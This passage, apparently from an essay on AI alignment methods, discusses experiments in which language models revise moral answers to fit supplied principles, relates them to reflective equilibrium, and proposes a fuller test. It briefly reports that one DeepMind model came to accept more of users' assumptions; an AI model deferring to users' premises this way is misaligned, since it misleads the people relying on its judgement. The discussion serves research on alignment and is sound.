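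In these comparisons, however, an answer counts as better if it follows the supplied principles more closely. If the list included the faulty principle about parents and medical treatment, a revision that told the doctor more firmly to withhold the blood transfusion should count as an improvement. The trained models revised their drafts more than 90 per cent of the time on questions that tended to provoke violations, but they never revised the principles.

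Bell and colleagues mention reflective equilibrium only when they discuss who writes the principles. A developer can change the list of principles and see the new answers immediately, without retraining the model. This could make it much easier to revise principles and judgements against each other. The developer would still have to notice that the answer about the transfusion was wrong, but could then amend the principle and check the same day how the new version handles other medical questions.

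### What the models were free to revise

Making a model's answers consistent improved them when the correct answers supported each other and the model already tended to give them, as in arithmetic. The moral experiments give no comparable evidence of better judgement. The DeepMind model became less sensitive to order but accepted more of users' assumptions, and Bell's models became better at applying principles that someone else had chosen.

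Most of these studies also tested only half of reflective equilibrium, because the models could revise their answers but not their principles, as in Constitutional AI.

A fuller test could start with a principle that has a known fault, such as the one about parents, and a set of cases that includes the transfusion. One copy of the model could revise only its answers, a second only the principle, and a third both. People who had not seen the revisions would then judge how each copy handled new cases. If the third copy did no better than the others, revising both would have produced no improvement that these people could recognise. Because they might share a bias with the model, the experimenters should also show them the amended principle afterwards and ask whether it changes their minds.
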